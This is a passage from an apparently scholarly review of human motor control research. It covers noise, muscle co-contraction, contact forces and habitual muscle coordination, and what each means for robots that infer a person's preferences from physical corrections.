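Part of a movement may also stay steady without the person trying to keep it steady. In *Same geometry, different dynamics*, Mangalam and Stergiou (2026) simulated a three-jointed arm with two kinds of random variation, one in which each deviation was independent of the last and one in which deviations tended to persist, with a correlation of 0.45 from one moment to the next. The analysis gave almost the same ratio for both, 8.69 and 8.67. They argue that a high ratio therefore can't show whether a person is actively correcting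 errors or the mechanics of the body are limiting them. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* describes a simulated arm with no sensory feedback. The arm still varied more along a target line than across it, because its stiffness was planned to suit the task.

Planned stiffness is not a serious problem for reward inference, because a person who stiffens their arm to stay on a line does care about the line. Passive mechanics are a bigger problem. If the robot's wrist joint is very stiff, the cup's tilt will hardly change however the person pushes, and the robot might conclude that they insist on that exact tilt.

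People also differ in how steady they can be. In *Altered regularity and stability of multi-finger force production*, the variance that affected the task was 79% lower in healthy adults than in people with mild cognitive impairment. A robot that inferred weights from variances would conclude that the healthy adults cared nearly five times as much about the task.

Finally, estimating a variance precisely takes more corrections than people usually give. With five corrections, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the variance. That is enough to detect a 49-fold difference in variance between two features, but not a twofold one.

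### Exploration and lasting differences

People explore more when they learn only whether they succeeded. Roth, Buggeln and colleagues (2024), in *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait*, had 36 people reach into a long, narrow target without seeing their hand. They could stop anywhere along its length. In one condition, they heard a pleasant sound and earned a little money if they stopped inside the target. In the other, they saw a dot where their hand had ended up. People explored more along the target's length with the reward than with the dot, and a second experiment with 36 people repeated this result. Participants with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward circuits, explored less than others when they received rewards.

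Roth and colleagues measured exploration by the correlation between one reach and the next. They acknowledge that this correlation can also arise passively, because small planning errors accumulate when nothing prompts the person to correct them. In either case, successive movements are not independent. The method of Losey and colleagues treats pushes as independent once θ is known, so it can count nearly the same evidence several times. If the correlation between successive pushes is 0.5, a long series provides only about as much information about the average push as an independent series one-third as long.

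Like the people who received only rewards, someone new to a robot may be able to tell whether it did what they wanted, but not how far off their push was. If so, their first pushes may partly be attempts to find out what works.

Lasting differences between people are large even in simple movements. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, 38 people pointed at targets at a comfortable pace, and their average speeds ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second. In *Intra-Subject and Inter-Subject Movement Variability Quantified with Muscle Synergies*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that patterns of muscle activity during reaching varied less within a person than between people. A review, *Perceptual-motor styles*, describes a study that used different mixtures of mechanical energy, smoothness and joint torque to explain how individuals reach with the whole body. People may therefore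 differ in what they minimize as well as in how much they mind effort.

Suppose two people want the same change, but one typically pushes with 5 newtons and the other with 15, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of their combined pushes is about 5.1 newtons. If a designer fits β to the combined data, the robot will give each person's pushes 1/26 of the weight it should when inferring what that person intends. It will also infer that the second person has the stronger preference, and further pushes will make it more confident of this. To avoid both errors, the robot has to estimate each person's usual force separately from the variation around it.

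### Pushes that change too much at once

Even a steady push can have effects the person didn't intend, because several of the robot arm's joints yield to it at once. For example, an arm holding a cup might have just two joints that bend up and down, each with a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian. The cup is 60 centimetres horizontally from the first joint and 30 centimetres from the second. Pushing down on the cup with 10 newtons produces torques of 6 and 3 newton-metres, which turn the joints by 0.1 and 0.05 radians. The cup drops by about 7.5 centimetres, but it also tilts by 0.15 radians, or nearly 9 degrees. To keep it level, the person would have to twist it while pushing.

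The deformed path that the robot treats as what the person wants has the same fault, because the formula bends each joint's path according to the torque at that joint. With seven joints, the side effects are harder for the person to predict.

Losey and colleagues designed their one-feature rule for such side effects. They derive it by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at a time. For each feature i, they consider how the features of the robot's best path would change if its weight θ̂ᵢ changed, and call this direction Jᵢ. If ΔΦ is the change in features that the push caused, they take

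P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|)

so the intended feature is most likely the one whose Jᵢ best matches the push. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so they assume that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that feature. This leaves the simple rule of updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the first section's example, the robot would learn about closeness to the table and ignore the tilt.

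The one-feature rule performed identically to the rule that updates every feature when a simulated person pushed exactly as intended. It did better only for the simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their body.

Losey and colleagues then compared the two rules with twelve people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The cup was too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in the other. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, but the researchers didn't tell them to correct one thing at a time.

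| Measure | Cup too high | Cup too high and at the wrong angle |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in height | One-feature rule worse (p < 0.001) | One-feature rule better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in angle | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature rule | Fewer with one-feature rule |

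The one-feature rule clearly reduced false learning, and participants also felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes with it (p < 0.01). But they did not push for less time or with less force, and they did not feel more successful at teaching the task. The rule did worst at the simplest job, teaching the robot about height when only height was wrong. Losey and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot discarded the information about height.

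The rule is wrong whenever a person deliberately changes two features with one push. It is also wrong when the side effect is larger than the intended change, and which change counts as larger again depends on how the designer scaled the features. Its shortcut for Jᵢ fails when features are linked. Suppose the only low route for the mug passes close to a laptop, so that moving the mug one unit closer to the table also moves it two units closer to the laptop. If someone who wants the mug low pushes it perfectly along that route, the robot will learn to approach laptops. The full calculation of Jᵢ would account for this link.

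### Inferring costs when movements are noisy

The one-feature rule discards part of a push as noise. Inverse optimal control, which searches for the costs that would make a movement optimal, can instead model the noise. It needs to do so because noise and effort can have the same effect on the average correction, as they did when two hands shared a correction. The best correction for each hand is then −e/(2 + r + c²), where r is the weight on effort and c is the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of the movement's size. If each hand corrects an error of 2 by an average of 0.8, then r + c² = 0.5, but the average alone doesn't determine r or c. The spread of the corrections gives c. If each hand's movement has a standard deviation of 0.4, half its average size, then c² = 0.25 and r = 0.25. A method that ignored the noise would estimate r as 0.5.

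*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) extended this approach to whole movements. The method assumes that the person uses feedback control that is optimal for some unknown set of costs, given signal-dependent noise. The researcher can see the movement, but not what the person sensed.

For each candidate set of costs, the method computes the best rules for estimating the state of the arm and for turning that estimate into commands. At each step of the recorded movement, it uses the movement so far to work out what the person probably believed about their arm, then predicts the next position. Signal-dependent noise makes the exact probabilities intractable, so the method approximates them with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. It then chooses the costs that make the recorded movement most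 probable.

Schultheis and colleagues tested this on simulated reaches with unknown costs on effort, final speed and final acceleration. With their full method, the typical error of the estimates was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error was 1.766 when they left signal-dependent noise out of the inference, and 0.702, about 26 times that of the full method, when they used constant noise with the correct average size. This last comparison is the most relevant to a fixed β, since it shows that getting the average amount of noise right is not enough to estimate the costs accurately.

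However, the simulated reaches came from the same model that the method assumes, so unless people move that way, the test doesn't show how much the noise matters. The method reproduced a monkey's recorded reaches convincingly, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs. The method also takes the noise level as given, which is risky if, as Nagamori and colleagues argue, variability depends on how a person controls their force.

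A robot could not easily use the method during a push. The method assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but a robot arm's dynamics are nonlinear. It also has to solve the control problem for every candidate set of costs, and each solution can take about a second even for a simple reach. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (2022) covers models with constant noise and models with sensorimotor noise, but it still assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

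More recent work has extended the movement models that such methods would have to invert. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) uses a nonlinear model to compute the best way to hold a forearm steady with two opposing muscles. The best strategy is to correct errors as they arise when sensory noise is low, but to rely less on feedback and tense both muscles together when it is high, even though this takes more effort. Two people with the same goal and the same dislike of effort might therefore use their muscles quite differently, just because one senses the arm's position less accurately.

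## Muscle co-contraction and the forces of contact

When people co-contract, or tense opposing muscles together, their arm becomes harder to move. In 1984, Neville Hogan explained this with a model of a forearm balanced upright on the elbow, which Bastien Berret and Frédéric Jean restate in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*. Two opposing muscles with activations u₁ and u₂ produce the torque

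T(u₁ − u₂) − K(u₁ + u₂)θ

where θ is the forearm's angle from upright, and T and K are constants. The first term turns the joint and depends on the difference between the activations. The second acts like a spring that pulls the forearm back towards upright. The stiffness of this spring depends on the sum of the activations, because a muscle resists stretching more when it is active. The pulls of opposing muscles cancel, but their stiffnesses add.

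Suppose one muscle has an activation of 0.3 and its opponent 0.1. If both rise by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is still 0.2, so the torque in the upright position stays the same. The sum rises from 0.4 to 1, which makes the joint 2.5 times as stiff. The sum of the squared activations rises from 0.10 to 0.52, so by that measure the person is making about five times the effort. In real arms, co-contraction can make a joint four to seven times as stiff, partly through reflexes.

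As with the two people pressing on the mug-carrying arm, a force sensor on the robot can't detect this extra effort. To detect the stiffness, the robot would have to nudge the person's arm unexpectedly and measure how strongly it resists, as researchers do. But people usually stiffen when they face unpredictable nudges, so the measurement would change the stiffness.

### Force that nobody meant as a message

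A stiff arm can also make the robot record force that the person didn't choose to apply. Suppose someone rests a hand on the robot without intending to correct it, and their arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. If the robot moves the hand 3 centimetres from where the person was holding it, the arm pushes back with 200 × 0.03 = 6 newtons. If the person relaxed their arm to 50 newtons per metre, the robot would record 1.5 newtons for the same movement.

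Under the basic update rule, the robot would change its weights four times as much when the person's arm was stiff, and the squared-force penalty would be 16 times as large. The push may still point in the right direction if the person was holding their hand where they wanted the mug, but its size depends on how tense they were rather than how much they cared about the mug's position.

People also push on robots when they are trying not to. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* (2026), Edraki, Serré and colleagues told 59 students to grip a robot handle firmly and follow it round an ellipse, 30 centimetres long and 10 wide, without dragging or pushing it. Each lap took three seconds. The robot was so stiff that pushing hardly affected its path. The students still exerted forces, typically of 1 to 2 newtons. On a robot with a stiffness of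 200 newtons per metre, forces of that size would shift the arm by 0.5 to 1 centimetre.

Each person's pattern of these forces repeated from lap to lap, so a robot couldn't remove it by averaging over laps. The forces were larger when the robot moved at a constant speed, as robots often do, than when it slowed in the curves, as a human hand would.

The arm's inertia seems to contribute to these contact forces. When Edraki and colleagues attached a 3-kilogram mass to the handle, about the mass of an arm, the force varied around the ellipse much as it did when people let the robot drag them. Actively following the robot reduced these forces but did not eliminate them. Only two people took part in this comparison. The researchers think people may also have failed to predict the robot's motion.

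Over three days of practice, people learned to push less against the unnatural motions, but only if a coloured cursor showed them when they were pushing too hard. The groups without this cursor were blindfolded, so people who can see the robot might do better.

### The least muscle effort is not the least force

Suppose a handle can move only in a circle, and keeping it moving takes a force of 4 newtons along the circle. One muscle, at an activation of 0.4, pulls the hand with 4 newtons along the circle and 4 newtons outward. Another muscle, also at 0.4, pulls with 4 newtons inward, which cancels the outward pull.

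| | One muscle | Both muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Force along the circle (N) | 4 | 4 |
| Outward force (N) | 4 | 0 |
| Squared force on the handle | 32 | 16 |
| Sum of squared activations | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The outward force does no work, because the handle can't move outward. Cancelling it would only add muscle effort, so a person minimizing effort would leave it. A robot with a squared-force penalty would infer that this person was working twice as hard as someone who used both muscles, when that person was making half the effort.

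The same thing happens in simulated sprint cycling, where the crank keeps the pedal on a circle. *Limiting radial pedal forces greatly reduces maximal power output and efficiency* found that the simulated cyclist had to switch off large thigh muscles early to avoid pushing outward along the crank. This reduced those muscles' power by 195 watts.

*Controlling Physical Interactions* (Koeppen, Huber and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people save muscle effort in this way. Three people moved a robot handle round a virtual 10-centimetre circle at a steady speed, taking 13.3 seconds per turn. The slow pace was meant to limit forces from the arm's own dynamics. A simplified model of the arm predicted that people who minimized muscle effort would exert radial forces that did no work, switch off each muscle whenever it could not contribute to the work, and show the same pattern of muscle activity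 clockwise and anticlockwise.

The participants did exert radial forces, but they did not switch their muscles off as predicted, and their muscle activity differed between the two directions. Koeppen and colleagues conclude that minimizing muscle effort was not a significant factor in this task. They suggest that the brain gives priority to reducing other things, such as the effort of computing the movement.

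The radial forces are only weak evidence that people save effort, since they can arise in other ways. Edraki and colleagues found sideways forces even in people who were trying to exert none. A springy arm will also press against the circle whenever the person aims slightly to one side of it.

The failed predictions are more informative, but they come from only three people. Even if all three behaved the same way, we could be 95% confident only that more than about 37% of people would do so. The predictions also depend on the arm model. If a model includes no benefit from stabilizing the arm, anyone who tenses a muscle for stability will seem to waste effort. Slow muscle deactivation is a less plausible explanation for the failures, because the delay matters in fast movements like sprint cycling and these participants had several seconds.

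The study by Edraki and colleagues used a similar task with many more people, and Dagmar Sternad worked on both studies. However, it measured force and not muscle activity, so it did not retest the predictions that failed.

### Why muscle models predict too little co-contraction

Models that minimize effort have the same problem in many other tasks. Mulla and Keir (2023) report in their review, *Neuromuscular control*, that even the most advanced ones systematically predict too little activity in opposing muscles. In these models, co-contraction adds effort without changing the net torque, so the solution with the least effort usually leaves it out.

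This doesn't mean people use their muscles wastefully. Mulla and Keir also describe studies that compared people's recorded muscle activity with the full range of activity that could have done the same job. The recorded activity was mostly near the low end of that range. People also co-contract less as they learn a new task.

Mulla and Keir suggest that people may settle for a good-enough solution, or the models may leave out constraints of the body. People may also have other goals, such as keeping a joint stable. At the shoulder, for example, the least-effort solution typically directs the force towards the rim of the socket, where a small disturbance could dislocate the joint.

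Some stability may take little extra effort. In a simulated cat's hind leg, using slightly more than the minimum effort made the leg much more stable. In a study of people holding a bent elbow as they tired, a model whose objective combined low effort and stiffness closely matched the recorded muscle activity (R² = 0.94). Effort had more weight than stiffness, but the weight on stiffness increased with fatigue. Mulla and Keir warn, however, that adding a goal to a model can never make its best fit worse, because the goal's weight can always be set to zero. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that people pursue the goal.

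### When co-contraction is worth the effort

Hogan's example of an upright forearm shows what people can gain from co-contraction. When the forearm tips slightly, gravity pulls it farther over. This pull grows by about 3 newton-metres per radian of tilt for a 1.44-kilogram forearm whose centre of mass is 21 centimetres from the elbow, and by about 11 with a 2.27-kilogram load in the hand. Without feedback, the forearm stays up only if the muscles' stiffness, K(u₁ + u₂), exceeds this rate. In simulations by Berret and Jean, a forearm without co-contraction fell over in about a second. The best amount of co-contraction was greater when the hand held a load or the noise was stronger.

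This benefit doesn't appear in many models because they contain no random disturbances, so the forearm never tips unexpectedly and stiffness has no use. Models based on optimal feedback control do include noise, but they usually correct an error by activating whichever muscle opposes it, which takes less effort than tensing both. Many of them also use linear equations, which have no term in which activation multiplies θ, so the muscles exert force but never become stiffer.

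Berret and Jean also simulated fast forearm movements to a target 5 degrees wide. Going from almost no co-contraction to strong co-contraction reduced the standard deviation of the final position from 3.35 to 1.89 degrees, but took 17 times as much effort. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, the share of hits rises from 54% to 81%. This result depends on the assumption that tensing both muscles adds very little noise, which Berret and Jean made because experiments had found that co-contraction does not make movements more variable.

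Disturbances from outside the body give people another reason to co-contract. Berret, Verdel and colleagues (2024), in *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty*, consider a push of size 1 that comes with probability α. The person has to choose a force f and a stiffness k in advance, at a cost of

f² + k² + q × (displacement)²

where q sets how much displacement matters. Setting f to −α cancels the average push. The push still varies around that average, with a variance of α(1 − α). If we ignore the short time the hand takes to settle, stiffness reduces the variance of the displacement to α(1 − α)/k². Stiffness and displacement together then cost k² + qα(1 − α)/k² on average, which is lowest at

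k = (qα(1 − α))^(1/4)

If the push always comes or never comes, the best stiffness is zero, because the person can cancel a predictable push directly. But a push that comes only 5% of the time calls for 66% as much stiffness as one that comes half the time. In the full calculation, stiffness also rises steeply at first, and a simulated arm with six muscles showed a less extreme version of this pattern. The researchers report that an experiment confirmed the pattern. People pointed by moving their wrist, and a torque disturbed them near the end of the movement with a probability that changed between blocks of trials.

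If people treat robots in the same way, a robot that lurches in one task out of 20 could lead them to stiffen their arms in all 20. A stiff arm would resist the robot's ordinary movements more strongly, and the robot might mistake that resistance for corrections.

This resistance should fade as people get used to the robot. According to *Feedback Gains modulate with Motor Memory Uncertainty* (2020), people quickly co-contract when the forces on their arm suddenly change, then gradually relax as they learn to anticipate the new forces. Heald and colleagues found that extra co-contraction speeds up this learning, so early effort that looks wasteful may be useful later.

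More recent simulations combine co-contraction with feedback. In *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, a simulated arm reached through a force field that pushed the hand farther off course the more it strayed. Co-contraction was strongest when the arm reached without vision. The arm then made very few corrections during the movement because it was already stiff enough to stay on course. If a person did the same, a robot could observe the fewest corrections when the person was working hardest.

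### Stiffening to feel a partner

When people hold on to a partner, their stiffness also affects how far they follow the partner's movements. In *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception*, Börner, Carboni and colleagues (2022) had 22 pairs of people follow the same moving target by bending their wrists. Motors linked their hands as if by a stiff spring, and a curtain kept the partners from seeing each other. Each person saw the target as either a sharp disc or a shifting cloud of dots. EMG showed that people co-contracted more when their partner saw the cloud but less when they saw it themselves.

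In an earlier model, people stiffen after large errors and relax after small ones to save effort. It wrongly predicts that people will co-contract more when their own view is blurred, since they then make larger errors. Börner and colleagues propose instead that people weigh effort against information. A person's own tracking has a variance σₒ², which falls as they stiffen, and the partner's guidance has a variance σₚ². The best combination of the two has the variance

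E = σₒ²σₚ² / (σₒ² + σₚ²)

The person chooses the co-contraction u that minimizes E + γu²/2, where γ is the weight on effort. Reducing σₒ² by a small amount reduces E by that amount times (σₚ²/(σₒ² + σₚ²))². This factor is 0.25 when both variances are 4, 0.56 when the partner's is 12 instead, and 0.06 when the person's own is 12 instead. Stiffening is therefore most worthwhile when the person sees well and the partner is unreliable.

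The earlier model's failure is stronger evidence than the new model's success, because Börner and colleagues fitted the new model's five parameters to co-contraction levels in only four conditions. The partner's view had a much smaller effect than the person's own, and no detectable effect when the person's own view was blurred. A follow-up, *Human Impedance Modulation to Improve Visuo-Haptic Perception* (2024), again found that people co-contracted more when they felt stronger disturbances. It argues that stiffening towards a blurred target would only add noise to the movement.

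These results seem to contradict the simulations in which an arm without vision needed more co-contraction. But the simulated arm lacked information about its own position, whereas the people in pairs were unsure where the target was and could get help from their partner. So uncertainty may make people either stiffen or relax, depending on what they are uncertain about. Someone who can't see the mug clearly might relax and let the robot lead, which the robot might misinterpret as approval.

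Leading another person is a closer parallel to correcting a robot. *Identification of Haptic Based Guiding Using Hard Reins* (Ranasinghe, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2015) studied 15 pairs in which one person used a rigid rein to lead a blindfolded partner along a winding path. The summed squared activity of four of the leader's arm muscles rose over about the first half of 20 trials and then fell. Leaders also came to rely more on predicting how their partner would move. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that people may learn to predict before they learn to save muscle effort. They identified the rise and fall from a fitted curve that can change direction only once, so the timing is uncertain. If people do learn in that order, their first pushes on an unfamiliar robot are a poor guide to how they trade effort against results.

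People may also prefer predictable forces to small ones. Sharif Razavian, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback in the Human Control*, studied 11 people who moved a virtual cup with a ball rolling inside it, sometimes through a sudden 20-newton jolt. They point out that smoothness and low effort were not enough to explain how people moved such objects in earlier experiments, where people seemed to care more about keeping the interaction stable and predictable.

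The simulated arm needed stiffness and damping to reproduce people's movements. With both, its movements depended much less on which cost function the model minimized. As with ordinary reaches, this makes it harder to infer people's cost functions from their movements.

### A better model, but a different penalty

The work on uncertainty makes it reasonable to keep assuming that people act optimally, as long as the model includes noise, limited information and muscles that stiffen. In such a model, a person can co-contract and still minimize a combination of error and muscle effort.

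This does not justify the penalty λ‖uₕ‖², because the force on the robot is a poor measure of that effort. Suppose someone tenses their arm because they expect the robot to lurch, but it moves exactly as they want. They may exert no force on it, so the penalty is zero even though their muscles are working hard. Another person relaxes and lets the robot drag their arm along. Their muscles do almost nothing, but the penalty counts the force from the arm's resistance and inertia as effort. No choice of λ can correct both errors, since the first person would need a larger penalty and the second a smaller one.

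To use the better model, a robot would need to estimate how stiff the person's arm is, how well they can see and how predictable they find the robot. It would have to measure at least some of these separately. Otherwise, it could attribute the same 6-newton push either to a relaxed person who strongly wants a change or to a tense person who wants none.

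## Habit in muscle coordination and movement

Someone who minimizes effort should change how they use their muscles when the effort each muscle requires changes, for example when one becomes weak. Even models in which co-contraction is optimal assume this. But people may keep doing what they usually do. A habit here means a pattern of muscle use or movement that persists after it stops being the least effortful or most accurate.

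Averaging over many pushes removes noise but leaves a habit, because a habit recurs. A person with a habit keeps the old pattern despite having had the chance to find a better one, instead of improving with practice as a slow learner does. Whether a pattern counts as habit or slow learning depends on how long researchers wait, since one that lasts two hours may be gone after two weeks.

Researchers can rarely identify a habit from ordinary movements, because the pattern a person has practised for decades may also take the least effort. They therefore have to change the muscles or the task and see whether the pattern changes too.

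### A wrist with a missing muscle

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, did this with a virtual wrist. Fifteen people, including two of the researchers, took part in at least one of four experiments. A device held each person's hand still and measured the force at the wrist. That force moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of 16 targets around it. Reaching a target took 22.5 newtons, and people had to hold the cursor there for a second.

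The researchers also recorded EMG from the five main wrist muscles. For each person, they calculated how strongly and in what direction each muscle should pull the cursor so that the five pulls together matched the targets as closely as possible. With this virtual wrist, EMG alone could move the cursor. People used their muscles in much the same way in both modes, so the virtual wrist was a good substitute for the real one, and the researchers could alter it without touching the person.

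The researchers first disconnected a muscle that bends the wrist back, so that its activity no longer moved the cursor. Two neighbouring muscles pull in similar directions and could compensate, so someone saving effort would gradually stop using the disconnected one. Instead, its activity rose to 2.87 times the earlier level in the six people tested and did not decline over 768 trials, about an hour and a half of practice.

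A simple example shows why a useless muscle might work harder. Suppose three muscles pull a cursor towards a target with 3, 4 and 3 newtons, and the middle one stops affecting the cursor. The other two supply only 6 of the 10 newtons needed. The person could raise those two to 5 newtons each and relax the middle one, which gives a sum of squared forces of 50. Scaling up all three, to 5, 6.7 and 5 newtons, would move the cursor just as far but give a sum of 94. The participants did something like scaling up all three. They changed the size and direction of their wrist force until the cursor reached the target, but produced that force with their usual mixture of muscles. Rescaling the old mixture accounted for 85% of the variance in muscle activity.

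In another experiment, the computer added random error to one muscle's signal in proportion to its activity, which made the cursor unsteady near the targets that muscle helped reach. After 768 trials, the six participants used the noisy muscle as much as before and its neighbours only about 3% more. This result might only mean that people give noise little weight, as O'Sullivan and colleagues found when people pressed with two fingers, so the result with the missing muscle is better evidence against the idea that people save effort.

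In both experiments, what people saw conflicted with what they felt, since the altered muscle still pulled normally on the real wrist. To remove this conflict, de Rugy and colleagues weakened a real muscle in seven people. They stimulated it electrically while forcing it to lengthen, which temporarily reduced its force by 15% to 72% but should have left its sensors intact. Minimizing the sum of squared activations would have required people to raise this muscle's activity by 17% on average, but they raised it by 80%, and every participant exceeded the prediction. Across all five muscles, activity was unrelated to the optimal prediction (r² = 0.06) but closely followed the old mixture of muscle activity, rescaled (r² = 0.87).

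The nervous system may be unable to produce the muscle patterns that an altered wrist requires, so the last experiment required patterns that people already used. Wrist muscles work differently with the palm up than with the palm down. Five people worked with the palm down while the cursor responded as if the palm were up. All five stayed closer to their palm-down pattern than to their palm-up pattern, although their patterns changed somewhat with practice (p = 0.041).

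### Good-enough control

*Learning to Use Muscles* (Loeb, 2021) explains such results by good-enough control, in which people find muscle patterns by trial and error from infancy onwards, keep those that work well enough, and reuse or blend them. To compute the best pattern for each task, the brain would need an accurate model of the muscles and of the spinal circuits that connect it to them, which Loeb considers impossibly complex. On this account, people can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse although a very different pattern would be better.

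Loeb describes a simulated arm with six muscles and 438 adjustable settings in its spinal circuits. Starting from random settings, trial and error always produced reaches that resembled people's in form and energy use, but different starting points led to very different settings. If the arm learned a second reach by modifying the settings for the first, it could make the reaches in between by blending the two sets of settings. Blending was unreliable when the arm learned the second reach from scratch. Staying close to an old solution may therefore be useful even when another would take less effort.

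The simulation shows that good-enough control could produce humanlike movement, but not that people use it. The account is also hard to refute unless it specifies how much wasted effort a person will tolerate. It does predict that people will keep a workable pattern after it becomes wasteful, and the wrist experiments support this.

### How long habits last

An hour and a half may be too little practice to find a better pattern. De Rugy and colleagues reply that people learned to hit the targets with the altered wrist in that time, and that about half of their movements gave them experience with the altered muscle. They ask why people could learn the task but not learn to do it with less effort.

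One possible answer is that the two kinds of learning happen at different speeds. In *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, Dal’Bello, Berger and colleagues (2026) discuss earlier experiments on muscle synergies, groups of muscles that people activate together in fixed proportions. The experimenters changed the directions in which arm muscles pulled a cursor. After some changes, people could still reach every target by using their old synergies in new amounts. Other changes required new combinations of muscles, which people learned more slowly. Their model reproduces this difference by adjusting both the synergies and the amounts after each error, though its synergies changed less than people's did.

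Economical movement may take weeks to develop. Loeb describes a monkey that made several hundred fast elbow movements a day. During the first week, it used three elbow muscles in similar ways. It then gradually came to favour the two better suited to speeding up the forearm.

People can also learn new patterns without giving up the old ones. In *Developing new intermuscular coordination patterns through an electromyographic signal-guided training* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2023), ten people trained for six weeks to activate the biceps separately from the brachioradialis, a forearm muscle that normally helps it bend the elbow. A cursor showed them the activity of both muscles. Their successes at activating the biceps alone rose from 19 in the first session to 110 in the seventh, two weeks later. By then they could also use the new patterns in a force task they hadn't trained on. But when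 the researchers asked them to do that task naturally, they used their old patterns, even after six weeks.

So the old grouping is not hard-wired. The test doesn't show that people would return to it unprompted, because the researchers told them to use their natural strategy. Together with the monkey's slow change, the test suggests that the wrist experiments measured people early in a process that takes weeks. Someone who corrects a robot a dozen times probably won't complete that process, but someone who uses the same robot every day might.

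### From the wrist to the whole arm

The wrist hardly moved in these experiments, and people might adapt better when movement gives them more feedback. Kistemaker and colleagues found some evidence against this in reaching experiments, where people kept their usual paths even when a force field made those paths take more effort. Pushing a stiff robot is somewhere between the two tasks, because the arm moves but much of the force goes into holding it against the controller's spring.

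Habits may also be close to optimal under the conditions in which people formed them. *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2013) simulated an unaltered wrist that minimized the sum of squared muscle activations. The synergies found in the simulated activity resembled those from real people. An effort penalty could therefore describe a person well in familiar conditions and fail when the conditions change.

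This also means synergies can appear in recordings even if the nervous system has no built-in groups. Loeb compares the analysis to studying a piano through a single composition. A few recurring patterns would describe how the pianist used the keys, even though the piano's 88 keys are independent.

Minimizing effort describes the wrist better than the whole arm. Borzelli, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*, recorded 17 shoulder and elbow muscles while people held a gentle force in each of 32 directions. They then calculated which muscle activity would produce the same forces with the least effort, defining effort either as the sum of squared activations of single muscles or as the sum of squared activations of synergies, groups in which every muscle activates together, even those that aren't needed.

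| Description of the muscle activity | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Least effort, single muscles | 0.02 |
| Least effort, synergies | 0.65 |
| Synergies combined freely to fit the recordings | 0.95 |

With an R² of 0.02, the single-muscle prediction was hardly better than assuming that each muscle always works at its average level. It also underestimated co-contraction by a little under half. Minimizing the effort of synergies did much better, but it had an advantage because the researchers extracted the synergies from the same recordings they then tried to predict. That advantage doesn't explain the whole improvement, since randomly constructed synergies did far worse. Borzelli and colleagues conclude that people combine synergies in a way that isn't optimal.

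The difference between wrist and arm may come from the number of muscles. Five muscles can produce a given wrist force in only a few ways, so the habitual way can't differ much from the one that takes the least effort. The 17 arm muscles allow many more. People push robots with the whole arm, so the arm result, where the fit was poorer, is more relevant.

### Bias towards recent movements

Habitual muscle coordination does not necessarily change the force a person applies to a robot. The people with a damaged muscle could still produce the force the task required, so a robot that measured only that force would have detected nothing unusual. Habits in the direction of a movement matter more for reward inference.

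After people repeat a movement, their next movements tend to resemble it, an effect researchers call use-dependent bias. In *Dissociable use-dependent processes for volitional goal-directed reaching* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022), ten people reached to a target that appeared in the same place on 87% of trials and in one of six other places on the rest. When it appeared elsewhere, their reaches started off too far towards the usual place. In a second experiment, 32 people saw the target half a second before they were allowed to move.

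| Angle between rare and usual target | Bias without a delay | Bias after a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.6° | 3.3° |
| 60° | 19.9° | 3.5° |
| 90° | 28.2° | 2.8° |

Without the delay, the bias was largest when people started quickly. Some reaches went almost straight to the usual target, as if people had prepared that movement in advance. Preparing it is reasonable when the target is there 87% of the time, so only the remaining bias of about 3 degrees is clearly habit. Rewarding accurate reaches to the usual target did not change that bias.

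If pushes on a robot showed the same biases, a 10-newton push would contain about 0.5 newtons of unintended sideways force when the person paused to think first, and up to 4.7 newtons when they rushed. Someone who has corrected the mug's height ten times and then suddenly has to push it away from a laptop might therefore push it down as well.

These numbers may not apply to other tasks. *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes* found little or no bias when people knew half a second ahead that they would have to move to a rare target. In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, the bias disappeared when people moved fast, but in the study by Tsay and colleagues it was largest when people started early. According to *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations*, the effects of repetition on the speed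 and direction of movement are mostly short-lived.

Recent work on choices also suggests that repetition has an effect independent of reward. The computational model in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) includes a tendency to repeat actions regardless of their past reward. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) found that habitual action sequences grew stronger with the number of repetitions alone. Neither paper concerns the force of a push, but both are consistent with the finding that reward did not affect the bias in reaching. The noisily rational model cannot represent this effect, because it makes an action more likely only if the action's reward rises relative to the alternatives.

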